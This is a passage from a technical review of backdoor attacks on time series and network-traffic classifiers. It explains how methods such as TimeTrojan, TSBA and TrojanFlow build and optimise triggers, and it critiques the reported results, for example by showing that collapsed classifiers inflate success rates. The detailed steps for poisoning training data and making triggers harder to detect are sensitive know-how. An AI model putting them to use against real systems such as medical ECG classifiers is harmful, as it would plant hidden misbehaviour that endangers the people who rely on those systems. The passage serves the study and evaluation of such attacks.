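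1. The attacker takes an unrelated time series dataset and resizes its series to the length that the model accepts.
2. For each series and each class, the attacker makes small, repeated changes until the model assigns the series to that class. This is the technique used to make adversarial examples. It turns the unrelated series into pseudo-data that cover all the model's classes.
3. The attacker records the model's logits for each altered series. Logits are the raw scores that the network converts into class probabilities.
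4. The attacker adds the trigger to a copy of each altered series and labels the copy with the target class.
5. The attacker continues training the model on both versions, but keeps the batch normalisation layers frozen.

The training in the last step minimises

average of ‖*z*′(*x*) − *z*(*x*)‖² + average of ℓ(*f*′(*x*′), *t*)

where *z*(*x*) stands for the logits recorded from the original model, *z*′(*x*) for those of the altered model, and *f*′ for the altered classifier. The first term, called logits alignment, penalises any change in the model's output on inputs without the trigger. The second is the loss on triggered inputs from the formal definition of a backdoor.

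Batch normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network using averages and variances from the training data. If these layers adapted to the pseudo-data, the network would process real signals differently from before. Freezing them preserves the original scaling, so the other weights have to learn the trigger.

Dong and colleagues removed these components one at a time and repeated the attack with a fixed trigger. They used two classifiers: InceptionTime, a convolutional network with filters of several lengths, and LSTMFCN, which combines an LSTM with convolutions. On ECG5000 the results were:

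| Version of the attack | InceptionTime, clean accuracy | InceptionTime, attack success | LSTMFCN, clean accuracy | LSTMFCN, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 93.9% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 99.9% |
| Batch normalisation not frozen | 94.1% | 19.6% | 94.4% | 7.0% |
| No logits alignment | 90.5% | 100.0% | 61.4% | 99.8% |
| No adversarial changes to the pseudo-data | 94.1% | 43.2% | 93.8% | 90.4% |

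On this dataset, freezing made the trigger effective and logits alignment protected clean accuracy. The benefit of the adversarial changes depended on the classifier.

The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. On Coffee, which has only 28 test series, LSTMFCN had a clean accuracy of 46.4% under the complete method. Without the adversarial changes, clean accuracy was 100% and the trigger still succeeded on 92.3% of series. In the study's main results, the complete method had a clean accuracy of 100% and a success rate of 84.6% with the same dataset, classifier and trigger type. Because two runs of the same setting differed this much, small differences in this study are hard to trust.

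### Classifiers that collapse to one class

In their main experiments, Dong and colleagues tested five triggers on eight UCR datasets with four classifiers, which gives 160 results. They took the trigger designs from Jiang and colleagues but obtained the opposite ranking. The fixed pattern averaged 86.3% and the random pattern 90.3%, while powerline noise at three wavelengths averaged 66.0% to 67.3%.

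Many of the individual results are suspicious because the attack success rate is exactly 100% and clean accuracy equals the target class's share of the test set. A classifier that gave every input the target label, with or without the trigger, would produce the same two numbers. Dong and colleagues evidently excluded the target class from the attack success rate, but such a classifier would still score 100% because it would give every remaining series the target label too.

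The study does not list the class shares, but most of them can be calculated from the success rates. On Coffee, the success rates between 0 and 100% are all multiples of one thirteenth, such as 30.8% and 84.6%, so 13 test series must belong to the non-target class. The test set has 28 series, according to *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026), which leaves 15 in the target class, or 53.6%. The same method works for Earthquakes, ECG200, Haptics and Wine, and the results for BirdChicken fit an even split.

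ECG5000 and TwoPatterns have too many test series for this method. For these two datasets, the evidence is that one classifier had exactly the same clean accuracy under several different triggers, each time with 100% attack success. Each dataset has 20 results in total:

| Dataset | Test series | Target class's share | Results that match a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BirdChicken | 20 | 50.0% | 7 |
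| Coffee | 28 | 53.6% | 7 |
| ECG200 | 100 | 36.0% | 3 |
| ECG5000 | 4,500 | 58.4% (inferred from repeated results) | 3 |
| Earthquakes | 139 | 74.8% | 13 |
| Haptics | 308 | 19.5% | 5 |
| TwoPatterns | 4,000 | 25.9% (inferred from repeated results) | 5 |
| Wine | 54 | 50.0% | 7 |

Fifty of the 160 results match. MACNN, a convolutional network with attention, accounts for 24 of them. On TwoPatterns, its clean accuracy fell from 100% to 25.9% under all five triggers. A user who tested such a model on ordinary data would reject it, so it does not meet the definition of a successful backdoor.

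The count is approximate because a classifier could correctly label exactly half of the 20 BirdChicken series without having collapsed, and because the criterion misses near-collapses. For example, an InceptionTime model on ECG200 had 100% attack success and a clean accuracy of 37.0%, one series above the target class's share.

Collapse is hardest to notice on Earthquakes because clean accuracy barely changes. InceptionTime scored 74.1% before the attack and 74.8% afterwards under every trigger. *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026) compares 11 classifiers on Earthquakes, and none scores above 74.8%. A model that always chooses the larger class is therefore as accurate as any of them, so clean accuracy cannot be used to detect collapse on this dataset.

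*UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018) provides a partial safeguard by publishing a "default error rate" for each dataset, the share of series that a classifier would get wrong by always guessing the most common class. For a backdoor, the relevant figure is the share of series in the target class, which may be a minority. On ECG200, always guessing the more common class gives an accuracy of 64%, but if the target is the less common class, always guessing it gives 36%.

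A more direct check is to measure how often the attacked model gives the target label to series from other classes when the trigger is absent. For a collapsed classifier this rate is 100%, so the trigger cannot raise it.

Leaving out the 50 suspect results changes the averages as follows:

| Trigger | Reported attack success | Matching results, out of 32 | Average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
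| Powerline noise, wavelength 5 | 67.3% | 9 | 54.5% |
| Powerline noise, wavelength 10 | 66.9% | 11 | 49.5% |
| Powerline noise, wavelength 20 | 66.0% | 9 | 52.7% |
| Fixed pattern | 86.3% | 9 | 80.9% |
| Random pattern | 90.3% | 12 | 84.5% |

The fixed pattern remains effective. In its 23 results that do not match a collapse, average clean accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.2%. With the random pattern, it fell from 83.9% to 75.0% in the 20 results that do not match a collapse.

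The correction weakens the powerline noise results the most. Dong and colleagues cited the slightly higher success of higher-frequency noise as support for their view that a trigger must clearly change the frequencies in a signal. The reported averages differ by only 1.3 percentage points, and they no longer rise with frequency once the suspect results are removed.

Collapse therefore does not explain why the two studies rank the triggers differently, but the amount of triggered training data might. Dong and colleagues paired every altered series with a triggered copy, so half of the training inputs carried the trigger, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues poisoned 10%. A short pattern that is hard to distinguish from the clean signal at 10% could be easy to learn at 50%, but none of these studies varied the poisoning rate of a fixed trigger while keeping the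 other conditions constant.

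## Triggers found by multi-objective optimisation

An attacker can search for a trigger that the classifier learns easily, rather than choosing a pattern in advance. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced TimeTrojan, a framework for this search, in *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification*. According to its abstract, they analysed what makes a backdoor effective, drew up principles for designing time series triggers, and framed the design as a "constrained multi-objective optimization", which they solved with an iterative algorithm.

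*Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), a paper on forecasting models, calls TimeTrojan the first targeted backdoor attack on time series classifiers, although Wang and colleagues published their attack on heartbeat classifiers two years before TimeTrojan. Later papers describe TimeTrojan's triggers in different ways. According to *BadTime*, TimeTrojan uses gradients to choose which time steps to alter and the differential evolution algorithm to choose the new values. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), another paper on forecasting, describes its static triggers as random noise and its dynamic triggers as adversarial perturbations. TimeTrojan probably has several versions, since Huang and colleagues call the one they tested "TimeTrojan-DE".

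### Why the attacker's goals conflict

An attacker training a backdoored classifier has to keep both the loss on triggered series (the attack loss) and the loss on clean series (the clean loss) low. If the attacker also designs the trigger *p*, a third objective is to keep the trigger small, as measured, for example, by the largest change to any single value, max |*p*ᵢ|.

A very small trigger leaves a series almost identical to the original, yet the classifier has to give the two versions different labels. Its output must therefore change sharply in response to a small change in the input, so ordinary variation between heartbeats may be enough to make it misclassify a clean one. A larger trigger makes the two versions easier for the classifier to separate but is also easier for a person or a detector to notice.

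Lin and colleagues saw this conflict when they trained a neural network to generate triggers for forecasting models. The network kept making the triggers larger. They suggest this is probably because forecasting models learn large deviations more easily.

### Pareto-optimal compromises

One trigger dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A trigger is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative dominates it. The three triggers in this table are invented:

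| Invented trigger | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Largest change, as a share of the signal's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 91% | 20% |
| B | 93% | 92% | 15% |
| C | 90% | 93% | 8% |

All three are Pareto-optimal, because switching from one to another improves at least one column and worsens at least one other. A fourth trigger with 88% success, 92% clean accuracy and a 10% change would not be Pareto-optimal, because C is better on all three goals. An attacker can discard dominated triggers without deciding which goal matters most, but must make that decision to choose among A, B and C.

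One way to decide is to combine the goals into a single score with a weighted sum. Suppose the score is attack success plus clean accuracy minus *w* times the size of the change, all in percentage points. With *w* = 0.5, A scores highest, with 180 against 177.5 for B and 179 for C. With *w* = 1, C scores highest, with 175 against 170 for both A and B. No value of *w* gives B the highest score, even though B is Pareto-optimal.

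A constraint limits how much the trigger may change the series. If the attacker picks the most successful trigger within that limit, the result is B when the limit is 15% and C when it is 10%.

For a trigger that an algorithm computes, the two approaches look like this:

- Weighted sum: minimise attack loss + *λ*₁ × clean loss + *λ*₂ × size of *p*
- Constraint: minimise attack loss + *λ*₁ × clean loss, subject to max |*p*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*

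Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in attack success can offset a very conspicuous trigger. A constraint on trigger size rules this out, but gives no reward for making the trigger smaller than the limit.

Lin and colleagues found that a penalty on trigger size was hard to tune, so they switched to a hard limit. They passed each raw output *ĝ* of their trigger network through the function *g* = *Δ* tanh(*ĝ*), which always lies between −*Δ* and *Δ*. If *Δ* is 0.2, a raw output of 0.1 becomes about 0.02, and a raw output of 5 becomes just under 0.2. They kept a weighted penalty to make the trigger's positive and negative values cancel out, so that it resembles ordinary fluctuation. Jiang and colleagues also used a hard limit, clipping their generated triggers to 10% of the signal's range.

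For TimeTrojan, Ding and colleagues set up a constrained multi-objective problem. This type of problem combines the two ideas, because the attacker balances several goals but considers only triggers within the limits.

### Alternating between the trigger and the classifier

The best trigger depends on the classifier's weights, and the weights depend on the triggers in the training data. Lin and colleagues write this as a nested problem, which for a classifier becomes

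minimise over *p*:  attack loss(*p*, *θ*\*), where *θ*\* are the weights that result from training on data containing *p*

An exact solution would require training a new classifier for every trigger the attacker considers. Iterative methods avoid this by alternating between improving the trigger with the classifier fixed and training the classifier with the trigger fixed. Lin and colleagues found that trigger quality fluctuated when they began with an untrained forecasting model, so they first trained the model alone for a while.

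The description of TimeTrojan in *BadTime* and the training schedule that Huang and colleagues used fit together as follows:

1. The attacker takes the current classifier and, for each series to be poisoned, finds the time steps that most affect the target class.
2. Differential evolution searches for new values at those steps.
3. The attacker trains the classifier on clean and triggered series until its performance stops improving.
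4. The attacker computes new triggers against the updated classifier and repeats the process. Huang and colleagues used three rounds.

### Choosing time steps by saliency

A saliency map shows how strongly each input value affects a model's output. A common version measures the saliency of time step *i* as

*s*ᵢ = |∂*f*ₜ(*x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ|

where *f*ₜ(*x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. Suppose the target is "normal" and the classifier gives an abnormal heartbeat a 10% probability of being normal. If raising the 60th value by 0.01 increases this probability to 10.4%, the saliency of that step is about 0.004 / 0.01 = 0.4. If the same change to the 120th value increases it to only 10.01%, the saliency there is about 0.01. The attacker would alter the 60th value first.

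This choice keeps most of the signal intact and makes it easier to find good values, because the search covers, for example, ten steps instead of all 140 in an ECG5000 heartbeat. However, saliency describes only the effect of very small changes to one value at a time. A step with low saliency may become important after a larger change or in combination with other steps.

Computing the map also requires access to the classifier's weights, or to a similar model that the attacker has trained. TimeTrojan-DE therefore needs gradients to choose positions, though not to search for values.

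### Searching for values with differential evolution

Differential evolution starts with a population of random candidates. Here each candidate is a list of changes, one for each selected time step. To improve a candidate, the algorithm picks three others, *a*, *b* and *c*, and forms

*m* = *a* + *F*(*b* − *c*)

where *F* is a constant that sets the step size. Suppose the trigger alters two time steps, *a* is (0.06, −0.02), *b* is (0.09, 0.03), *c* is (0.05, 0.05) and *F* is 0.5. Then *m* is (0.08, −0.03). The algorithm next mixes *m* with the candidate it is trying to improve. If that candidate is (0.01, 0.04), the mixture might take its first value from *m* and keep its own second value, which gives (0.08, 0.04). If the mixture does better on the attacker's goals, it replaces the candidate. The algorithm repeats this for the whole population over many generations.

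Candidates are usually far apart at first, so the differences between them produce large steps. The steps shrink as the population gathers around good solutions. The algorithm only has to compare results, so it also works when the goals have no useful gradient, as with a limit on the number of altered time steps.

An evolutionary algorithm maintains a population of candidates, so it can keep several Pareto-optimal compromises at once. *LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) used an evolutionary algorithm to optimise triggers for image classifiers for several goals together.

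The disadvantage is that the search needs many trials. With hypothetical but plausible settings of 50 candidates and 100 generations, it runs the classifier 5,000 times for a single series. A gradient indicates how to change all the values at once, so gradient methods need far fewer steps. PGD, a gradient attack that Huang and colleagues tested for comparison, used 20 steps.

### Attack success in 2022 and 2025

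Ding and colleagues tested TimeTrojan on six neural network classifiers and six real datasets. They report that in most cases the attack success rate was 100% and accuracy on clean samples did not fall. They also describe the method as suitable for a wide range of classifiers.

Huang and colleagues repeated the attack in 2025 with five classifiers on three small datasets. They used it as a comparison for their new attack, FreqBack, which fits triggers to the frequencies a model relies on. Three of the five researchers, Yuanmin Huang, Mi Zhang and Min Yang, had also worked on the original study, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the method, but the re-run is not an independent replication.

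Climate contains greenhouse gas concentrations, and Epilepsy contains accelerometer recordings of four activities. The table also gives the success rates of the static noise segment and of JSMA, an attack adapted from image recognition that selects important positions and then optimises the changes there. All figures are averages over the five classifiers:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, TimeTrojan | Attack success, TimeTrojan | Attack success, JSMA | Attack success, static noise |
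|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 93.3% | 92.0% | 100.0% | 73.0% | 85.3% |
| Epilepsy | 94.9% | 90.9% | 89.5% | 72.0% | 63.3% |
| RacketSports | 84.6% | 76.1% | 95.7% | 82.3% | 71.5% |

Huang and colleagues print an average clean accuracy of 90.0% for TimeTrojan on Climate, but their five individual results average 92.0%.

These success rates are high for a difficult task. The targets were again random wrong labels, so a classifier that always predicted one class would have succeeded only about a quarter of the time on RacketSports, which has four classes. However, the poisoning rate was again 50%, which helps the attacker. Seven of the 15 combinations of classifier and dataset reached 100%, five of them on Climate, so the re-run only partly matches the original study's claim of 100% success in "most cases".

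The plain CNN had the worst results. On Epilepsy, the attack succeeded on only 56.4% of series with the CNN, compared with at least 96.4% with the other four classifiers. On RacketSports, the CNN's clean accuracy fell from 82.0% to 52.5%, or 18 more errors on a test set of 61 series, while the average for the other four fell only from 85.3% to 82.0%. The optimised trigger may not be the main cause of the CNN's drop, since the static noise segment reduced the same CNN's accuracy to 54.1%.

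The comparison with JSMA is the closest available test of whether the evolutionary search helps, because both methods choose positions before values. TimeTrojan succeeded more often on all three datasets, by 13 to 27 percentage points, but it also used far more computation. The re-run covers only two of the attacker's three goals, because it does not report the size of TimeTrojan's triggers, which the constraints are meant to keep small. A larger trigger is easier to learn, so part of the advantage could come from bigger changes to the signal.

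### Running time

The main objection to TimeTrojan is its cost. Huang and colleagues measured how long it took to make triggers for a whole training set, using the BiRNN classifier. They compared it with TSBA, the attack by Jiang and colleagues in which a neural network writes the triggers:

| Dataset | Time steps per series | Training series | TimeTrojan, total | TimeTrojan, per series | TSBA, total |
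|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RacketSports | 30 | 242 | 7,691 s (2.1 hours) | 32 s | 19.4 s |
| Epilepsy | 206 | 220 | 44,233 s (12.3 hours) | 201 s | 13.2 s |
| UWave | 315 | 352 | 123,028 s (34.2 hours) | 350 s | 28.2 s |

TimeTrojan took about 400 times as long as TSBA on RacketSports and about 4,400 times as long on UWave. In all three cases, its running time was roughly one second per time step for each series. This may be because BiRNN is a recurrent network, so each trial takes longer on a longer series. Classifiers that process all steps in parallel could behave differently, but the study timed only BiRNN.

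Huang and colleagues explain that part of the gap arose because the central processor was a bottleneck and TimeTrojan had to handle the series one after another. The searches for different series are independent within a round, so a better program could run many of them at once.

The test machine had 32 processor cores. If 32 searches had run at once, each on its own core and without slowing the others, the total time would have fallen to roughly 4 minutes on RacketSports, 23 minutes on Epilepsy and 64 minutes on UWave. That is still 12 to 136 times as long as TSBA takes. Even if every series had its own processor, the search would take 32 to 350 seconds, longer than TSBA takes for the entire training set.

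A graphics processor could also shorten each search by testing all the candidates in a generation at once. The generations must still run one after another, because each builds on the results of the last. Most of the measured gap therefore seems to come from the program being sequential, but a smaller gap would probably remain with this kind of search.

An attacker who poisons a dataset once may accept 34 hours of computing. The computing time is a bigger obstacle when the attacker uses the backdoor, because every new series needs its own search. At one second per time step, the search for a heartbeat with 140 values would take more than two minutes, while the next heartbeat arrives in less than a second. At this speed, the attack could alter stored recordings but not a live signal.

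TimeTrojan takes so long to run that Huang and colleagues tested its success only on small datasets. They left out UWave, even though they had timed the attack on it. At the same speed, one pass over ElectricDevices, which has 8,926 training series of 96 steps, would take about ten days per classifier.

Test-time attacks on forecasting models have a similar problem. Yang, Zou and Zhang pointed out that existing black-box methods, which work without access to a model's internals, must query the target model continually, which takes more resources as the model and data become more complex. They observed that the resulting perturbations follow patterns a model can learn, and they proposed a learning-based attack to replace the repeated search.

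## Triggers written by a neural network for each sample

A trigger generator is a neural network that takes a series and outputs a trigger for it. Once trained, it computes each new trigger in a single pass, whereas TimeTrojan needs a new search for every series. The best-known example for time series is TSBA (Time Series Backdoor Attack), which Jiang and colleagues released in 2022 and published at the SaTML security conference in 2023.

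### Sample-specific triggers for images

TSBA adapts an idea from image recognition. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) call an attack input-aware if the trigger is a function *g*(*x*) of the clean input *x*. They wanted to evade defences that search for one pattern that sends every image to the target class. If each image has its own trigger, such a pattern may not exist.

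A function can still return the same output for every input, so Nguyen and Tran added two requirements. Different images must receive different triggers, and a trigger made for one image must not work on another. To enforce the first requirement, they added a diversity loss for pairs of images:

‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖ / ‖*g*(*x*₁) − *g*(*x*₂)‖

This loss is large when two different images receive nearly the same trigger. To enforce the second requirement, they put some triggers on the wrong images during training and kept those images' correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 99.3% of triggers worked on the image they were made for. The classifier correctly labelled 88.2% of images that carried another image's trigger. Without either training technique, the generator produced one pattern for all images and the attack behaved like BadNets.

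*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses steganography, which hides messages inside other data. An encoder network hides a short text, such as the name of the target class, in each image as faint noise. The noise varies with the image even though the text is always the same. The attacker trains the encoder separately from the victim's classifier and only needs to poison the training data.

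### The TSBA generator

The TSBA generator has four layers. For a univariate series, they work as follows:

| Layer | Function | Values per time step |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 15 steps wide | Responds to short shapes in the signal | 128 |
| Convolution, 21 steps wide | Combines those responses over a longer stretch | 512 |
| Fully connected | Condenses the result | 256 |
| Fully connected, with tanh | Outputs the trigger, as a number between −1 and 1 | 1 |

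For a multivariate series, the layer sizes grow with the number of variables. The trigger always has the same length as the series.

The output sizes in the paper suggest that the fully connected layers process each time step separately. If so, the trigger at each step depends only on the signal's value at that step and the 17 values on either side. This 35-value window covers a quarter of an ECG5000 heartbeat. The generator applies the same rule along the whole series, using about 1.5 million weights.

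A clip then limits the trigger. The attacker computes

*x*′ = *x* + clip(*g*(*x*), −*ξ*, *ξ*), where *ξ* = 0.1 × (max *x* − min *x*)

If a heartbeat's values run from −3 to 2, its range is 5 and *ξ* is 0.5. An output of 0.3 stays unchanged, while an output of 0.8 becomes 0.5.

### Training the generator and classifier together

Like TimeTrojan, TSBA alternates between improving the triggers and training the classifier:

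1. The attacker trains the classifier on clean series alone for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). This "warm start" is necessary because an untrained classifier gives the generator little useful feedback.
2. The attacker draws 10% of the training series at random for poisoning.
3. With the classifier *f* fixed, the attacker adjusts the generator to lower Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *t*), the loss on the triggered series with respect to the target class *t*.
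4. With the generator fixed, the attacker computes new triggers for the chosen series. The classifier then trains on all the clean series with their correct labels, plus the triggered copies labelled *t*. It minimises the sum of the losses on both, as in the formal definition of a backdoor.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 for up to 500 epochs.

In step 3, the gradient passes through the classifier to the generator. It shows whether raising or lowering the value at each time step would make the target class more probable, and the generator's weights change accordingly. In step 4, the classifier learns to respond more strongly to the triggers the generator currently produces.

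In the version Jiang and colleagues call TSBA-A, the attacker controls training, gives the finished classifier to the victim and keeps the generator. In TSBA-B, the attacker can only poison data, so they use the generator to make poisoned samples, and the victim trains a new classifier on a dataset that contains them.

### Whether TSBA is a generative adversarial network

In their introduction, Jiang and colleagues write that TSBA uses generative adversarial networks (GANs) to make triggered series as realistic as real ones. A GAN trains a generator network to produce artificial examples and a discriminator network to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator misclassifies as real, which moves its output closer to the real data.

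The published algorithm for TSBA has no discriminator. The only other network is the classifier, and its training is cooperative with the generator's because both training steps lower the same loss on triggered series. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a trigger generator of this kind for images. The paper describes the generator as inspired by GANs but trained jointly with the target model instead of a discriminator. TSBA is also better described this way than as a GAN.

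To turn TSBA into a GAN, the attacker could add a discriminator *h* that outputs the probability that a series is real. For each series, the two networks would then minimise

- Generator: ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *t*) − *μ* log *h*(*x*′)
- Discriminator: −log *h*(*x*) − log(1 − *h*(*x*′))

where *μ* sets the importance of realism relative to attack success. Suppose one trigger slightly raises a peak whose height varies between heartbeats anyway, and another adds a ripple to a stretch that is flat in every clean beat. If both stay within the clip and have the same effect on the classifier, TSBA's loss treats them as equally good. A discriminator would probably learn to recognise the ripple, and the second term of the generator's loss would then penalise it.

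Li and colleagues trained their image encoder with a similar network, called a critic, and two other penalties on visible changes. Training TSBA with a discriminator could make the attack less successful by removing differences between clean and triggered series that the classifier needs to recognise the trigger.

Without a discriminator, only clipping and the network's architecture limit the trigger. Clipping limits the size of each change but not the trigger's shape. The architecture favours smooth triggers, because the windows for neighbouring steps share 34 of their 35 values, but it does not guarantee them.

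TSBA also lacks a diversity loss, so its triggers are sample-specific only in the sense that the generator takes the sample as input. Jiang and colleagues argue that a victim who found the trigger in several series could not remove it from others without the generator. This is true only if the triggers differ enough, and Jiang and colleagues did not test whether a trigger made for one series works on another. The image studies suggest that the triggers may be too similar. Nguyen and Tran's generator reverted to a single pattern without the extra training devices, and Salem and colleagues found that their triggers for handwritten digits looked very similar until they made the generator more random.

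### Results under the two threat models

Jiang and colleagues tested TSBA in the same way as their simple triggers, on eight univariate and five multivariate datasets with three classifiers. Each version of the attack has 39 results, and each result is an average over the ten runs of the cross-validation:

| Version | Average attack success | Range of attack success | Average loss of clean accuracy, univariate | Average loss of clean accuracy, multivariate |
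|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSBA-A, attacker controls training | 99.0% | 94.5–100% | 2.45 points | 2.25 points |
| TSBA-B, attacker only poisons data | 81.6% | 69.4–94.0% | 5.09 points | 4.63 points |

When the attacker controlled training, the attack succeeded every time in 19 of the 39 results. The paper reports an average success rate of 98.2% for the other 20. On ECG5000, the success rate was 100% for the TCN and ResNet and 99.5% for the LSTM.

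The attack's success rate on ECG5000 fell to between 84.1% and 89.0% when the attacker could only poison data. A drop is expected because the generator has adapted to one classifier and the victim trains another. The poisoned samples are also fixed before the victim starts training, so the victim's classifier cannot influence the triggers.

TSBA-B still did better on average than the powerline noise that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison, which succeeded 74.0% of the time. On KickvsPunch, a set of motion recordings, however, the noise scored slightly higher with the ResNet (75.9% against 75.8%) and the LSTM (76.0% against 75.4%). These two results contradict their statement that TSBA-B had a significantly higher success rate in all experiments.

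Results on KickvsPunch are weak evidence for any attack. The dataset has only 26 series in two classes. The classifiers without a backdoor were only 51.1% to 54.0% accurate, about what guessing would achieve if the classes were equally common, so an attacker gains little by controlling such a model.

On the BirdChicken dataset, the generator had at most four poisoned series to learn from, yet TSBA-A reached 100% success with all three classifiers. The generator may have learned one pattern that suits nearly every series, or the classifiers may have been easy to fool even before the attack, and neither explanation requires a trigger tailored to each sample.

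Jiang and colleagues may also have raised the scores slightly by stopping training when attack success and clean accuracy were best on the validation set. They mention no separate data for the final measurement.

### A universal generator

To build the TSBA-B generator, the attacker needs data similar to the victim's and a classifier to train against. In the experiments, the attacker had the victim's entire training set, which is a strong assumption for someone who can supposedly only insert a few altered series.

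Jiang and colleagues also built a universal generator that avoids this requirement. It has one extra convolutional layer, with a width of 8 steps and 1,024 filters for a univariate series. They trained it on ten other univariate datasets from the UCR archive, using a random sample of this data and a random target class in each round. They then used the generator, without further training, to poison 10% of each of the original 13 datasets. For multivariate series, they applied it to each variable separately.

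The universal generator's average attack success rate was about 80%, 1.5 percentage points below TSBA-B's, and clean accuracy was about 2 points higher. The largest drop in attack success was 4 points, for the LSTM on BirdChicken. On KickvsPunch, the universal generator did slightly better than the dataset's own generator with all three classifiers.

This small difference suggests that when the attacker only poisons data, the victim's classifier learns to associate the trigger with the target class from the poisoned samples and their labels. The universal generator was not trained on the victim's dataset, and its target changed throughout training, so its triggers can resemble the victim's target class only by accident. Whether the generator was trained on the same kind of signal seems to matter little for learning this association.

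The comparison does not show that the triggers need to be sample-specific. A useful control would be a fixed trigger with the same amplitude and smoothness, such as the average of the generator's outputs. If it worked equally well, the attacker would not need to read the signal before altering it. The powerline noise is a poor control because it is larger in amplitude and less smooth.

### Random targets and a single target

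In 2025, Huang and colleagues challenged TSBA's success rates. They repeated the attack on eight datasets under the same conditions as their static attack, poisoning half the training data and giving each triggered series a random wrong label as its target. In a second test, they used the same target for all triggered series, as in the original study.

The next table gives the average success rates over the five classifiers and the highest rate to expect from a generator that is not given the target.

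| Dataset | Classes | Expected maximum without knowing the target | Attack success, random targets | Attack success, single target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 2 | 100% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Climate | 3 | 50% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| Synthetic | 3 | 50% | 41.8% | 99.5% |
| Stock | 3 | 50% | 34.5% | 89.6% |
| Epilepsy | 4 | 33.3% | 22.9% | 92.9% |
| RacketSports | 4 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 95.1% |
| ElectricDevices | 7 | 16.7% | 14.4% | 98.6% |
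| UWave | 8 | 14.3% | 11.8% | 99.0% |

TSBA succeeded about 90% to 100% of the time with a single target, but with random targets its average success rate was below 50% on every dataset except Eye.

The random-target test requires a trigger that depends on the target label, but the generator's only input is the series, so it produces the same trigger for every target. If an experimenter assigns a UWave gesture target 3 in one trial and target 5 in another, the classifier receives the same triggered series both times and gives the same label, so at least one trial must fail. If there are *k* classes and all wrong labels are equally likely to be the target, the expected success rate cannot exceed 1/(*k* − 1). The rate is lower if the classifier still gives some triggered series their correct label, because the correct label is never the target.

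The generator could memorise the target that each training series happened to receive, but this would not help with new series. Eye has two classes and so only one wrong label, which means the true class determines the target. That explains why TSBA did much better on Eye. Nguyen and Tran tested a similar situation with images by making the target the class after the true one in the list. Their generator did not receive the target either, but the image's true class determined it, and the attack succeeded on at least 93% of images in each dataset.

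Huang and colleagues attribute TSBA's poor results to the generator's limited information about the target label. Earlier in the paper, however, they use the same results to argue that TSBA disturbs the wrong frequencies. The random-target results don't support this argument, because changing the frequencies would not give the generator the target label. Their other comparison methods did use the target label, since the static attack had a different noise segment for each class and the gradient attacks computed each trigger for its assigned label.

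An attacker who wants to choose a label for each sample could give the label to the generator as a second input. Salem and colleagues did this for images, with success rates close to 100% for all labels. Huang and colleagues did not try it with TSBA.

The single-target results largely confirm the original findings for an attacker who controls training. On the two datasets with the same name in both studies, the rates are also similar:

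| Dataset | Attack success in Jiang and colleagues | Attack success in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ElectricDevices | 99.4–100% | 96.2–99.8% |
| UWave | 96.4–99.1% | 97.6–100% |

Clean accuracy fell more in the later study, by an average of 5.6 points over the eight datasets. The plain CNN had some of the largest losses, falling from 60.5% to 29.2% on ElectricDevices and from 75.0% to 48.9% on UWave. A user who checked the model's accuracy would notice drops of this size. Jiang and colleagues did not test the plain CNN in their main experiments, and they poisoned far fewer series, so either difference could explain the later study's larger losses.

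### TrojanFlow and network traffic

*TrojanFlow* (Ning, Xin and Wu, 2022) trained a generator jointly with a classifier of sequential data before TSBA did. The classifier identifies which application produced a stream of encrypted network traffic. Its input series is a list of 256 packet sizes, which can reveal the application without the content being read. For example, video streaming produces many large packets, while chat produces smaller ones of varying size.

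Real traffic restricts the trigger. The attacker can enlarge a packet by adding meaningless bytes that the recipient removes, but cannot shrink it without losing data. Packet sizes must also be whole numbers below the network's limit. If *m* is the generator's output for the current stretch of traffic, *TrojanFlow* computes the altered sizes as

*x*′ = min(*x* + max(round(*m*), 0), 1514)

A generator output of 0.8 adds one byte to a packet, while outputs of 0.3 and −2 add nothing.

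The generator is an autoencoder that receives the sizes of 512 packets, the current 256 and the preceding 256. During training, the researchers cut a random stretch of 256 packets from each sequence of 512, because a victim could begin recording at any point. Most time series backdoor experiments avoid this difficulty by using series that are already segmented.

Training alternates after every batch of 64 samples. The classifier first learns from clean and triggered traffic, and then the generator minimises

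classification loss + *λ*‖*m*‖

where ‖*m*‖ measures the size of the trigger. TSBA gives the generator no reward for making a trigger smaller than the clip allows, whereas this penalty always favours smaller triggers. Like TSBA, TrojanFlow has no discriminator.

Ning and colleagues took 1,000 samples from each of ten applications and used each application as the target in turn. They poisoned 20% of the training data from the other nine. In the results below, overhead means the extra data that the trigger adds to the traffic:

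| Trigger | Attack success, CNN | Attack success, recurrent network | Clean accuracy, CNN | Clean accuracy, recurrent network | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanFlow | 99.6% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 0.02% |
| Sine wave | 62.1% | 55.5% | 94.7% | 91.8% | 40.6% |
| Fixed block of 16 large packets | 12.2% | 11.8% | 96.6% | 95.2% | 9.2% |

The fixed block did barely better than random guessing among ten applications. The researchers explain that random cutting can remove a short trigger, while TrojanFlow spreads its changes over the whole sequence. Part of TrojanFlow's advantage may therefore come from the length of its trigger rather than from generating a different one for each sample. But the sine wave also covers the whole sequence, and it did much worse despite a far higher overhead.

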